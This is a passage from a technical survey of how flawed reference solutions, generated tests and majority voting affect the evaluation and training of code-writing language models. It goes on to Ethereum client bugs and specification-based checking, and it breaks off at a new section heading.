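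The repairs did not resolve every failure. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) left out one problem from HumanEval+ and one from its sister benchmark, MBPP+, because their references failed their own tests in the study's software. The original references also remain in use. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) checked a collection that Jin and Chen had built to measure how well language models review code. The collection paired supposedly correct programs from HumanEval, MBPP and other benchmarks with buggy versions. Of the "correct" programs, 17 of the 164 from HumanEval and 8 of the 91 from MBPP failed the stronger tests.

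Each MBPP test file in this collection defined its checks inside a function but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag called the checks, all 252 failed.

Farrag excluded three more MBPP programs that had passed their tests, because counterexamples showed they were wrong. For two of them, no test input triggered the fault. The third had the same fault as the MBPP+ reference, so comparing their outputs could not have revealed it on any input.

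Six language models reviewed the programs and found more errors. When a model rejected a "correct" program, it also proposed a fix, and an automatic filter ran both versions on the same generated inputs. Their outputs differed in 82 cases. In 64 of these, the input was valid under the problem statement, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the original program in only 2. A tester who used the original programs as references would have wrongly counted those 57 differences as errors in the fixes.

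Farrag then examined all 135 audited "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected. Of these, 38 were already known to be defective, and Farrag found 39 more. Many were Java translations that failed when a number grew too large for its type or when a remainder was negative.

Correcting the labels changed the study's main result. Under the original labels, models that had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes appeared to reject 16.0% of correct programs. Under the corrected labels, they rejected 5.9%, or 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numeric limit still count as correct. The search for errors concentrated on rejected programs, so faults that every model overlooked probably remain.

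### Recent benchmarks and training sets

Siddeeq and colleagues checked their own benchmark before releasing it. For each Python task, an author who had not written the task tried to break its reference solution and tests. The table shows the main defects in the first 138 tasks, some of which had several.

| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong solution | 59 |
| Tests require behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 28 |
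| Reference fails or contradicts its own tests | 7 |
| Reference has a security flaw | 5 |
| Task is ill-posed or mishandles parallel execution | 3 |

The team then graded the same 1,890 AI-written programs with the old and the new tests. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9.0%). Of these, 83 had passed and now failed, while 87 had failed and now passed. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average score only rose from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and the worst model nearly doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

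These figures also give the error rates of the old tests, if the new verdicts are right. The old tests passed about 1,720 programs, and 4.8% of those were false passes. They failed about 170, and roughly half of those were false rejections. On an easy benchmark, where most programs are correct, a few bad tests can account for a large share of the failures. The false rejection rate may be somewhat too high, because the models had worked from the corrected descriptions, which the old tests did not always match.

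In other projects, false rejections were far more common than false passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite for agents that rebuild old software. Its developers found 28 defects in their grading program, of which 24 made it reject correct work and 2 made it accept wrong work. They found one when three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference's. The reference had multiplied its figures by a factor that the specification never defined. Such counts probably understate false passes, since people are more likely to investigate a rejected program than an accepted one.

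*SciCode-Verified* (2026) found wrong reference outputs, overly tight tolerances, and tests that depended on random numbers in an existing benchmark of scientific code. For five subproblems, the expected values changed even though the reference code was byte-for-byte identical, because newer versions of the surrounding software calculated them differently.

The largest errors were in CodeContests, a training set of about 13,600 contest problems. A program had generated many of its test inputs by altering existing ones. Wang and colleagues wrote validators for the problems and found that only 67.1% of these inputs were legal. They also compared the tests' results with the original contest verdicts on 1.72 million programs submitted by competitors. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Besides the illegal inputs, the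 main reason was that CodeContests had no checkers for problems with several valid outputs.

Errors in reference solutions can carry over into research on testing if it treats every difference from a reference as a fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected AI-written programs whose outputs differed from those of references they assumed to be correct. For each task, they kept the program that differed on the fewest tests, to get faults that were hard to find. Tests with model-written expected outputs caught only 1% to 2% of these faults.

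However, a correct program would also differ on very few tests if the reference were wrong only in a rare case. Picking the rarest differences may have raised the share of cases in which the reference was at fault and the program was right, so a correct expected output could not "catch" it. If the references are mostly right, this can't explain most of the low detection rate, but checking a sample of the differences by hand would have made the study stronger. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It calls a model-written test valid if its expected output matches the reference's, so a test that is right where the reference is wrong counts as invalid. By this measure, 75.6% of tests were valid on one set of problems and 70.8% on another.

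### When the verdict is a training reward

A wrong verdict in a contest costs someone points. In *reinforcement learning*, it changes the model. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of +1 to a program that passed every test and −1 to any other. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by computing its *advantage*,

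*A* = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the election problem. Six are correct, and two use the jury's wrong method. If the grader uses the jury's outputs, the two wrong programs get a reward of +1 and the six correct ones get −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the wrong programs have an advantage of 1.73 and the correct ones −0.58. With a correct reference, the signs would be reversed. The model learns to make the jury's mistake, and its measured score rises as it does.

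If all eight attempts are correct, they all get −1. No attempt is better than the average, so the group wastes computing time without changing the model. The same happens if the reference has an odd fault that no attempt reproduces. The dangerous references are therefore those with mistakes that the model also tends to make, such as a tempting but wrong shortcut. Comparison is also worst at finding these shared mistakes.

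A missing checker has a milder effect. In the shortest-path example, training would reward the model for printing "1 2 5" and penalise it for printing "1 3 5". The model might learn to try towns in numerical order, as the jury's program apparently does. That habit is harmless in itself, but the training would have treated correct programs as failures.

Wang and colleagues tested how much a model improves when it is trained with better verdicts. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on CodeContests and, separately, on their improved version of it, which had new inputs and checkers. Then they tested both models on recent contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

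| Problems | Solved after training with the old tests | Solved after training with the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The better tests helped at every level, but the gains are small considering how many correct programs the old tests rejected. The advantage formula may explain why. When the old tests rejected nearly every program for a problem, most groups of attempts would have had identical rewards, so training on that problem would have wasted effort but taught the model little that was wrong.

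The experiment doesn't show how harmful a wrong reference is. Both versions took their expected outputs from programs accepted in the original contest, and the new version changed both the inputs and the checkers. To measure this harm, researchers could plant known mistakes in some references and see whether the trained model repeats them on new problems.

### What the repairs cost

Checking the inputs is the easiest fix, because a language model can write the validator from the problem statement. Wang and colleagues tested each validator on the sample inputs in the statement. This reveals validators that are too strict, but they had no automatic way to find validators that omit a rule.

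Models can also write checkers. The system in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) uses a model to decide whether a problem needs a checker and later has a model review the one written. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a loop in which the model revises its checker after being shown cases the checker got wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experience, faulty checkers mostly rejected correct answers, and the model still failed to write correct checkers for some problems.

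The instructions in *Solvita* (2026) forbid the checker from reading the jury's answer. This protects the checker from a wrong reference, but it then has to judge correctness without one. If the problem asks for an optimal answer, the checker has to find the optimum itself, often by a brute-force search that works only on small inputs.

A benchmark can also leave out problems with several valid outputs, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) did. This avoids false rejections and takes almost no effort. But if a quarter of contest problems are of this kind, the benchmark omits a large and distinctive part of the subject.

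Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but it can also cause false rejections. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests reduced false passes on 120 of 257 problems. On one problem, they caught 26 wrong programs that had passed before, but they also failed three programs previously marked correct. Manual inspection showed that those three labels were wrong, though the tests could have been wrong instead. When many similar programs fail a new test, they may share a bug, or the test may check for something the problem doesn't require.

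Several accepted human-written programs make a better reference than one. A grader can keep only the inputs on which they all agree, and Liang and colleagues found that most of the inputs this removes break the problem's rules. But it takes more computing time and also removes some legal inputs on which one accepted program is wrong, which may be the most useful tests. Agreement also fails to reveal an error when all the programs make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million submissions on about 200 tests each, more than 300 million runs in total, on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. Their largest set of tests nearly doubled the number of problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones.

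People have to settle the remaining disagreements, which is slow. Siddeeq and colleagues needed a second author for every task and a third for disputes, and they still dropped three tasks that nobody could repair. In *SciCode-Verified*, another reviewer had to reproduce each defect and try to refute its correction. After one correction, the team had to redesign the tests for six later subproblems that depended on it. Even after careful reading, 29 of the 135 rejected programs that Farrag examined remained ambiguous because the problem statement didn't settle what they should do.

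Reviewing disagreements also misses cases where the candidate and the reference give the same wrong answer. Many developers run the reference through its own grader before release, which finds crashes and broken tests. But if the reference produced the expected outputs, it will match them even when they are wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends adding a few answers worked out by hand from the specification. For the election problem, one such answer would have been enough to reveal the error, provided that whoever worked it out thought of giving votes away.

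## Choosing among AI-written programs by agreement when there is no reference

Unlike a contest jury, someone who asks a language model for a new program usually has no reference solution, because nobody has written the program yet. One remedy is to ask for many versions, run them all on the same inputs and keep one that behaves like most of the others. Compiler testers use a similar majority vote, but their compilers come from separate teams, while the AI-written versions often come from a single model.

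### Grouping programs by what they do

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The model writes 50 candidate programs for a task. It also lists ten kinds of input, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", and writes five inputs of each kind. Every candidate runs on all 50 inputs, and candidates with identical outputs and errors form a group. The procedure picks the largest group, preferring groups in which no program crashed, and returns the shortest program in it.

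In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule. A candidate scores a point each time its output on an input matches another candidate's, and they select the candidate with the highest score. They also use the most common output for each input as the expected answer. These answers can all be right even if every program is wrong on some input. For example, if three programs are each wrong on only one input, and a different one each, at least two of the three outputs for any input are right.

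All these rules assume, in the words of *UCoder* (2025), that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". The correct programs then don't need a majority. If they make up 25% of the candidates and the rest split into fifteen kinds of wrong behaviour with 5% each, the correct group is still the largest. *CoSPlay* (2026) proves that the largest group will eventually be the correct one as the number of independent candidates grows, provided that the wrong outputs are scattered enough. That condition can fail when many candidates make the same mistake.

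### Ten candidates, six with the same misreading

Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models 865 programming tasks, and all six failed on 114 of them. In one of these tasks, the program receives a string of brackets and must decide whether deleting zero or more of them can leave a balanced string with one pair inside another. This is possible if two opening brackets come before two closing ones, with or without other brackets in between. All six models wrongly treated the task as the familiar exercise of checking balanced brackets, and their programs answered "yes" at the first sign of nesting.

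Suppose a model writes ten candidates for this task. Six make this kind of mistake by counting the brackets currently open and answering "yes" if a closing bracket arrives while at least two are open. Three candidates are correct. The last answers "yes" whenever the string has at least two brackets of each kind, in any order.

| Input | Right answer | Six candidates | Three candidates | One candidate |
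|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `()()` | no | no | no | yes |
| `(()` | no | yes | no | no |
| `()())` | yes | no | yes | yes |

The largest group has six members, so the procedure returns a program that is wrong on two of the four inputs. If the majority outputs became the expected answers in a test suite, each of the three correct programs would fail two tests.

The last two inputs separate the six programs from the three, so the inputs are not the problem. With only the first two, all nine programs would form one group, and whether the selected program was right would depend on which one was shortest.

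More candidates would make the result worse, because they make the vote more likely to pick whatever the model does most often. If each attempt has a 60% chance of making this mistake and a 30% chance of being correct, the correct programs would almost never form the largest group among a hundred attempts.

Some of the 114 failures are due to flawed benchmark problems rather than the models. Two thirds of the failures come from one benchmark, in which Sharifloo and colleagues found many vague descriptions paired with overly strict tests.

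### Differential testing as a way to choose

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* presents a tool called DiffCodeGen, which chooses a program without asking a language model to judge the candidates. "Test-time scaling" means spending more computation on each task when the model is in use, instead of training it further. The tool works in six steps:

1. A model writes 18 candidates for the same task, with enough randomness to make them differ.
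2. DiffCodeGen picks one candidate at random. For one minute, a program called a *fuzzer* alters that candidate's inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of its code.
3. All 18 candidates run on the inputs that the fuzzer kept.
4. For each pair of candidates, DiffCodeGen calculates a distance, which is the share of inputs on which their results differ.
5. Each candidate starts as its own group. DiffCodeGen keeps merging the two groups with the smallest average distance until only two remain.
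6. It returns the *medoid* of the larger group, the candidate with the smallest total distance to the other members.

On the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, choosing programs by agreement raised the share of solved tasks by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points compared with a single attempt. GPT-4o mini rose from 40.9% to 54.4%. GPT-5 nano, a stronger model with less room for improvement, rose from 88.5% to 91.2%. Rewording the task 18 times, for example by adding a greeting or a joke, mostly worked no better than repeating the same request.

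A simpler method has a model write the test cases and picks the candidate that agrees best with the others. DiffCodeGen scored higher than this method on six of seven models, including GPT-4o mini (54.4% against 46.6%), but lower on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (47.9% against 50.8%). On a smaller Qwen model, DiffCodeGen took 47 minutes instead of 2.7 hours and used about a sixth of the input tokens.

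Most of the gain comes from choosing a central program, not from grouping the candidates. With GPT-4.1 nano, a single attempt solved 47.4% of the tasks, and the medoid of all 18 candidates solved 53.4%. Splitting the candidates into two groups before choosing added only one more percentage point.

The choice of inputs may be a weakness, because the fuzzer explores only one candidate's code. If that candidate has no special code for an empty list, the fuzzer is less likely to keep an empty list as an input. DiffCodeGen's developers argue that which candidate is fuzzed should matter little, since all the candidates are written for the same request. But they acknowledge that the tool may pick a wrong program with high confidence if most candidates share a misconception or the request is ambiguous.

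In their results with GPT-4.1 nano, the larger group contained at least 90% of the candidates on 293 of 511 tasks. But the selected programs solved only about 278 of the 511 tasks, so at least about 15 of the 293 choices must have been wrong despite the high agreement.

### Inputs matter more than the voting rule

Jiang and colleagues used three Gemini models to compare three rules for counting agreement. With the same inputs, the rules gave results within 1.4 points of each other, but changing the source of the inputs changed the results by up to 11.3 points. In one setting, the largest group of agreeing programs was correct on 97.2% of tasks with inputs from the ten planned categories, 89.4% with random inputs, and 86.6% with only the examples from the task description.

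A badly designed vote can do worse than no vote. One common method discards every candidate that crashes on any generated input, even if the input is illegal. This method scored between 39% and 77%, while taking the first candidate with valid syntax scored above 90%.

Choosing a program from the largest group that agreed helped little on the easy tasks in MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. It beat taking the first valid candidate in only two of nine settings and did worse in five.

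Across the study's two benchmarks, there were 119 errors in which the procedure chose a group with no correct candidate even though one existed elsewhere. These errors came from 52 problems, 34 of which caused errors in more than one setting, which suggests that the mistakes were systematic rather than bad luck. The largest group averaged about 26 of the 50 candidates on these problems, compared with 38 to 48 normally, so a small winning group is a useful warning that the choice may be wrong.

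### Training a model on majority answers

Launer and colleagues tested selection on LiveCodeBench, using the benchmark's own inputs. One small Qwen model solved 30.8% of tasks with a single attempt. Choosing among 64 attempts by agreement raised this to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9% of tasks, so choosing by agreement achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

They then trained the model with the majority outputs as expected answers. A program received a reward of 1 if it matched them on every input and 0 otherwise. In one run, the success rate of a single attempt rose to 36.9%, but the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt fell to 45.0%. The success rate of selection by agreement also fell slightly, to 40.5%. Both drops are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the model learned to solve anything new.

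Launer and colleagues attribute the problem to rewarding wrong programs that agree with each other. This has the same effect as training on a jury's wrong solution.

### How often AI-written programs fail together

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured joint failures on a much wider range of tasks than the repeated Launch Interceptor study. They started with 1,651 contest-style problems and kept 224 after removing those that were too hard, too easy or too short, and six that had several valid outputs. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using prompts that asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination of model, language and prompt gave 900 programs per problem.

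Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, with expected outputs from human-written solutions. Programs first had to pass three basic tests. About 41% of all programs failed this step, 19% passed it but failed a later test, and 40% passed every test.

The analysis compares pairs of programs that each failed at least one test. If program *i* fails *F*ᵢ of *T* tests and program *j* fails *F*ⱼ, the number of shared failures expected by chance is

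*E* = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ / *T*.

Suppose there are 20 tests, and the programs fail 4 and 5 of them. Each of the first program's failures has a 5-in-20 chance of being one of the second's, so they should share 4 × 5 / 20 = 1 failure. The variance is

*F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ(*T* − *F*ᵢ)(*T* − *F*ⱼ) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)) = 0.63.

If the programs actually share four failures, the result is 3.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

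On ordinary tests, the average pair's shared failures were 2.04 standard deviations above the number expected by chance, and the excess was significant for 65.9% of pairs. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to 71.78%. Part of this excess comes from the effect of hard inputs that Eckhardt and Lee described, because the formula treats all tests as equally difficult. Separating the edge cases reduces this effect but does not remove it.

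Nogueira and colleagues also simulated majority votes. Average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They compared each gain with the gain they would have seen if the programs failed independently.

| How the group was formed | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
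|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

These fractions are easier to interpret than the reliabilities. The starting value of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the filtering results, in which only about two thirds of the programs that passed the basic tests passed every test.

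The simulation may also understate what selection by agreement can do, because its vote succeeds only when more than half of the programs are right. If two of five programs are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the two correct programs form the largest group, but the simulated vote fails.

### Why changing the model helps most

A model tends to solve a problem the same way each time. On a 0-to-1 scale of code similarity, two C++ programs for the same problem averaged 0.76 if they came from the same model and 0.55 if they came from different ones. Using the same kind of prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. Even asking for an unconventional solution mostly changed the wording of the code and left the mistakes the same.

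Changing the programming language has a moderate effect. Libraries and number types differ between languages and can cause different failures, but a wrong method is still wrong after translation. Changing the model means that a different system chooses the method.

Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. One problem required working out how values in a grid were connected. Its 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored where the values were. Half of these programs came from two models. In another problem, 254 programs were too slow on large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them. A tester can detect these timeouts without comparing outputs.

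The drawback of mixing models is that some are much weaker than others. The strongest model, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 on its own. No combination beat it, and the best pair reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues used mostly small or older models, so the absolute figures may not apply to current ones.

### Different models, same wrong answer

Several studies outside programming measure how often different models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong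 answers more often, even if they came from different companies.

The rate was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

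These rates don't carry over directly to programs. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers to agree on, while two faulty programs have many chances to differ over dozens of inputs. But for yes-or-no tasks such as the bracket problem, two programs that are wrong on the same input always give the same answer to it.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a test of 18 models on 63 hard contest programming problems. Every model failed the same 5 problems (7.9%), so no rule for choosing among their programs could score above 92.1%. The best single model scored 82.5%. With only five such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

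In another of Chen's experiments, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar quality. A vote among three such models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. When the models differed in quality, a vote of three usually did worse than the best model alone, because the weaker models could outvote it.

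A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explains why accuracy can matter more than variety. Gorbett and colleagues look at pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

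In one set of measurements, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. The measured rate of joint errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. A second way of reading the models' judgements gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairing models from different families brought no clear benefit.

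### Tests written after the code

Instead of comparing several programs, a developer may ask the model that wrote a program to test it too. The tests then contain a second version of the answer, but the model writes it while it can see the first. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how much this weakens the tests.

Five models each wrote ten programs for every task in three Python benchmarks. For each task, the researchers considered programs that gave wrong outputs but failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the one that failed the fewest. Each model then wrote tests either in a new conversation, where it saw only the task description, or in the same conversation as the faulty program. A test counted as finding the fault if the faulty program failed it and the benchmark's reference passed.

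Tests the models wrote from the description alone found about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests they wrote after seeing the code. All five models showed this drop, which ranged from 7.9 to 17.7 points.

In a related comparison, the models wrote tests in new conversations. Those that saw both the description and the faulty program found 13.2 points fewer faults on average than those that saw only the description. Showing them only the program lowered fault detection by just another 1.9 points, so the models apparently relied mostly on the code once they had it. Asking them to summarise the code, reason step by step or check their own tests did not eliminate the difference.

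The number of tests does not explain the result, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests when it checked its own work (7,789 instead of 4,374) and still found fewer faults. Tests based on the description were often less likely than the others to trigger the faulty behaviour, but they found more faults, which suggests that their expected outputs were better.

Choosing the programs with the fewest failures has the same drawback as in the study by Hamidi and colleagues, because the reference may be wrong in some of those cases. This could lower all the detection rates, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods, since both were tested on the same programs.

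Other common measures of test quality don't reveal the problem either. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen analysed over 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for Java code. When a model wrote tests from code that might be faulty, coverage (the share of the code that the tests ran) no longer reliably predicted whether they found the bug.

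### A better choice without a guarantee

Agreement can make a model noticeably more useful even though it can't certify any particular answer. Suppose that for each of 80 tasks out of 100, 70% of a model's attempts are right. For each of the other 20, 70% of its attempts make the same mistake and 30% are right. A single attempt per task solves 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the tasks on average. With many attempts and good test inputs, choosing a program from the largest group that agrees solves nearly all of the first 80 tasks and almost none of the other 20, or about 80% in total.

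That is a gain of 18 points. But the winning group contains about 70% of the candidates on every task, whether the group is right or wrong, so its size doesn't help identify the 20 wrong answers. The higher average still helps a developer who has to pick one program anyway. However, a grader who treats the winning outputs as correct would mark down every correct program on those 20 tasks.

The smaller groups are worth keeping because their disagreements with the majority show which inputs to check by hand. In the bracket example, the candidates disagree about `(()`. A person can see at once that it has two opening brackets but only one closing bracket, so the answer must be "no". That single check is enough to overrule the majority.

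When a program's answers contradict each other, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't expose the rest, because in those cases both models accept the false claim and reject the true one without contradicting themselves.

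The six bracket programs fail a check of this kind. Adding a bracket to a string can never change the correct answer from "yes" to "no", because the added bracket can always be deleted. But the six programs output "yes" for `(()` and "no" for `()()`, which is the same string with a closing bracket inserted after the first character.

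## Ethereum clients: when implementations share a misreading of the specification

Separate teams of professional programmers can misread a specification in the same way, as the language models did with the bracket task. This is a particular concern for Ethereum, a blockchain on which many computers keep a shared record of payments and of small programs called contracts. Each computer, or node, runs a *client* that carries out every transaction in a new block and works out the resulting balances and stored data.

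Several teams have written Ethereum clients in different programming languages. Van der Wijden (2021) explains in *FuzzyVM* that this helps the network survive attacks and bugs, and lets developers test the clients against each other. But all nodes have to reach the same result. A node that disagrees with the rest can't validate their blocks, so it ends up on a separate version of the chain. If many nodes make the same mistake, the network splits.

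### Comparing two clients

In *differential fuzzing*, a fuzzer generates the inputs for a differential test. *Finding Consensus Bugs in Ethereum via Multi-transaction Differential Fuzzing* (Yang, Kim and Chun, 2021) describes one such tool, Fluffy. It compared Geth and OpenEthereum, the clients that 98% of nodes used in August 2020.

Earlier fuzzers set up some accounts, ran one transaction and compared the results. This misses some bugs because a client may store the same balance in different ways. For example, an account with no ether, Ethereum's currency, may be a new entry in the client's memory or an old entry marked as deleted that still contains 3 ether. Fluffy therefore runs an average of about nine transactions in a row and compares the accounts at every step.

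This exposed a bug in how Geth deleted contracts. Suppose a contract destroys itself and then receives 2 ether in the same transaction. Under the specification, everything at that address is deleted when the transaction ends, including the ether. Geth marked the contract as deleted but kept the 2 ether balance in memory. If the next transaction sent 1 ether to the address, Geth gave it a balance of 3 ether instead of 1.

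Fluffy also found that Geth sometimes returned a reference to data when it should have returned a copy. If a contract copied the number 50 and then overwrote the original with 249, the copy changed to 249 too.

Yang and colleagues reported both bugs in 2020. According to *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem* (karalabe, 2020), Geth's developers silently fixed the copying bug five days after the July report. But some nodes kept running older versions, and in November somebody deliberately triggered the bug. Those nodes split from the rest of the network, several popular services went down, and exchanges stopped trading ether. The network later discarded about 30 blocks containing transfers worth roughly $8.6 million.

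Yang and colleagues tested Fluffy by putting 11 real bugs, including the two new ones, back into the clients. Fluffy found 10 within 12 hours, though three of these needed a special setting or an earlier version of the tool. It missed the other, which only very specific inputs trigger. Each bug was in only one client, so the other client could serve as the reference. *LOKI* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later found 20 vulnerabilities in four blockchain systems, but 14 were memory errors, which testers can often detect without a second client.

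### When the clients agree on a wrong result

Suppose a specification keeps an old fee "until block 100", which is meant to include block 100, but every client team starts the new fee at that block. All the clients then charge the same wrong fee in block 100, so comparing them cannot reveal the error, whichever transactions are tested.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They knew of no case in which several clients had the same bug, and they suggested comparing many versions of many clients. In an earlier incident, however, two clients made similar mistakes. Buterin (2016), in *Security alert [11/24/2016]*, reports that Geth failed to restore certain deleted accounts when a transaction ran out of gas. The mistake in Parity, as OpenEthereum was then called, affected a narrower set of cases. After its repair, Geth matched Parity even where Buterin describes Parity's behaviour as incorrect.

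More clients were wrong in two incidents in 2025, both on test networks, where developers try out upgrades before they reach the main network. On Holesky in February, Geth, Nethermind and Besu had the wrong address for the contract that receives deposits from people who want to become validators. All three accepted an invalid block (Seri-Levi, *The Pectra Holesky Incident*). Most of the network ran one of these clients, so a large majority of validators approved the block. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block 28 Feb 2025* (2025) lists Erigon and Reth as the clients that worked correctly. Comparing all five clients on such a block would have shown a difference, but a majority vote would have chosen the wrong result.

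Every client failed on Sepolia in March. The upgrade included Ethereum Improvement Proposal 6110 (EIP-6110), under which clients read new deposits from the *events*, or log messages, that the deposit contract emits. According to the earlier text of *EIP-6110*, this contract emitted only deposit events, so clients did not need to filter out others.

That assumption held on the main network but failed on Sepolia, where the contract accepted deposits only from holders of a special token, so each deposit also produced a token-transfer event. According to *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (Van der Wijden, 2025), Geth expected 576 bytes of deposit data, found 32 and reported an error. The other clients followed the same rule and also reported errors. Any block with a deposit was therefore invalid, and the nodes produced empty blocks. An unknown user then discovered that anyone could trigger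 the error by transferring zero tokens.

The client teams deployed a fix six and a half hours after the upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation's *Sepolia Pectra incident* (2025) attributes the failure to Sepolia's configuration and rules it out on the main network. The corrected text of *EIP-6110* (Kalinin, Ryan and Davies, 2022) gives Sepolia as an example of why clients must filter out irrelevant events.

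Comparing the clients would not have revealed this fault, because they all correctly followed a wrong rule. The developers noticed it quickly because error messages appeared and blocks were empty. If every client had recorded the wrong deposit amounts, the network would probably have kept running normally.

### Turning the specification into a checklist

*SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) looks for shared misreadings by checking each client against the specification. A language model first collects the requirements, recognising them by words such as "must" or "should". It links each one to its source text and finds the code in every client that should fulfil it. SPECA turns the requirements into a checklist of properties, using a database of more than 50 known kinds of vulnerability.

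AI agents then read the client code that should meet each requirement and write tests for boundary cases. When one client fails an item, they look for the same mistake in the others, since teams that read the same text may have misunderstood it in the same way. A person spends about 10 minutes reviewing each report and another 30 minutes on those worth submitting.

Kamba and Sannai entered SPECA in a four-week contest to find flaws in the code that 11 clients had added for the Fusaka upgrade. They submitted 54 reports, and the organisers accepted 17. Thirteen of those came from taking a mistake found in one client and looking for it in the others. In one example, two clients lacked the same check on a slot, the short period in which a validator may propose a block. Comparing only those two would probably not have exposed the missing check, because neither would have rejected the input.

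The contest doesn't show that a comparison of all 11 clients would have missed these faults, though. Kamba and Sannai report no mistake that every client made, and two clients had no accepted findings. The 13 reports are also weak evidence of how often teams misread the same rule, because they came from a search for repeats of a known mistake. Of the 17 accepted reports, 16 were in the lowest category, which covers improvements without a direct effect on security.

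SPECA missed all seven flaws that the organisers rated medium or high. Four depended on details or unstated assumptions in the specification, two on timing and one on an outside library. Of the 37 rejected reports, 21 relied on wrong assumptions about trust or scope. The agents treated messages from the part of a node that runs transactions as possibly hostile, but under the contest rules that part was trusted. Another eight described known problems, five were wrong about the code, and three were unrelated to the upgrade.

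A later version of SPECA first records which parts of the system trust each other. It found 3 of 11 known flaws in six clients, including two of the three rated high. But Kamba and Sannai designed it after studying what the first version missed, so it may do worse on other upgrades.

They also suspect that AI coding assistants make shared mistakes more common, because separate teams use the same few models. They didn't test this, but the circle fault in the 2026 Launch Interceptor study appeared in programs written by agents from several vendors.

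SPECA assumes that the specification is correct. Under the original EIP-6110, it would have passed every client that reported an error on an unexpected event, and it might have flagged a client that sensibly ignored the event.

### Planting faults in code that two engines share

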